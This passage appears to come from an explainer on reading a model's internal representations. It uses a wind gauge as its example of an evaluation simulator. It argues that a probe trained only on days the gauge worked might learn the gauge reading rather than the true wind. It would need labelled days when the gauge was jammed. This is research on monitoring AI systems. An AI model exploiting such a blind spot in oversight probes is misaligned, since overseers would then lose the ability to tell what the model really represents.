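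Looking inside the network might get around this, since the evaluation simulator may still represent the real wind in its activations. Researchers could train a probe to find it, as they did for the board in Othello-GPT. But if they trained the probe only on days when the gauge worked, it might pick up what the gauge showed instead of whether the wind blew. To tell the two apart, they would need data from at least a few days when the gauge was jammed and they knew the real wind from another source.
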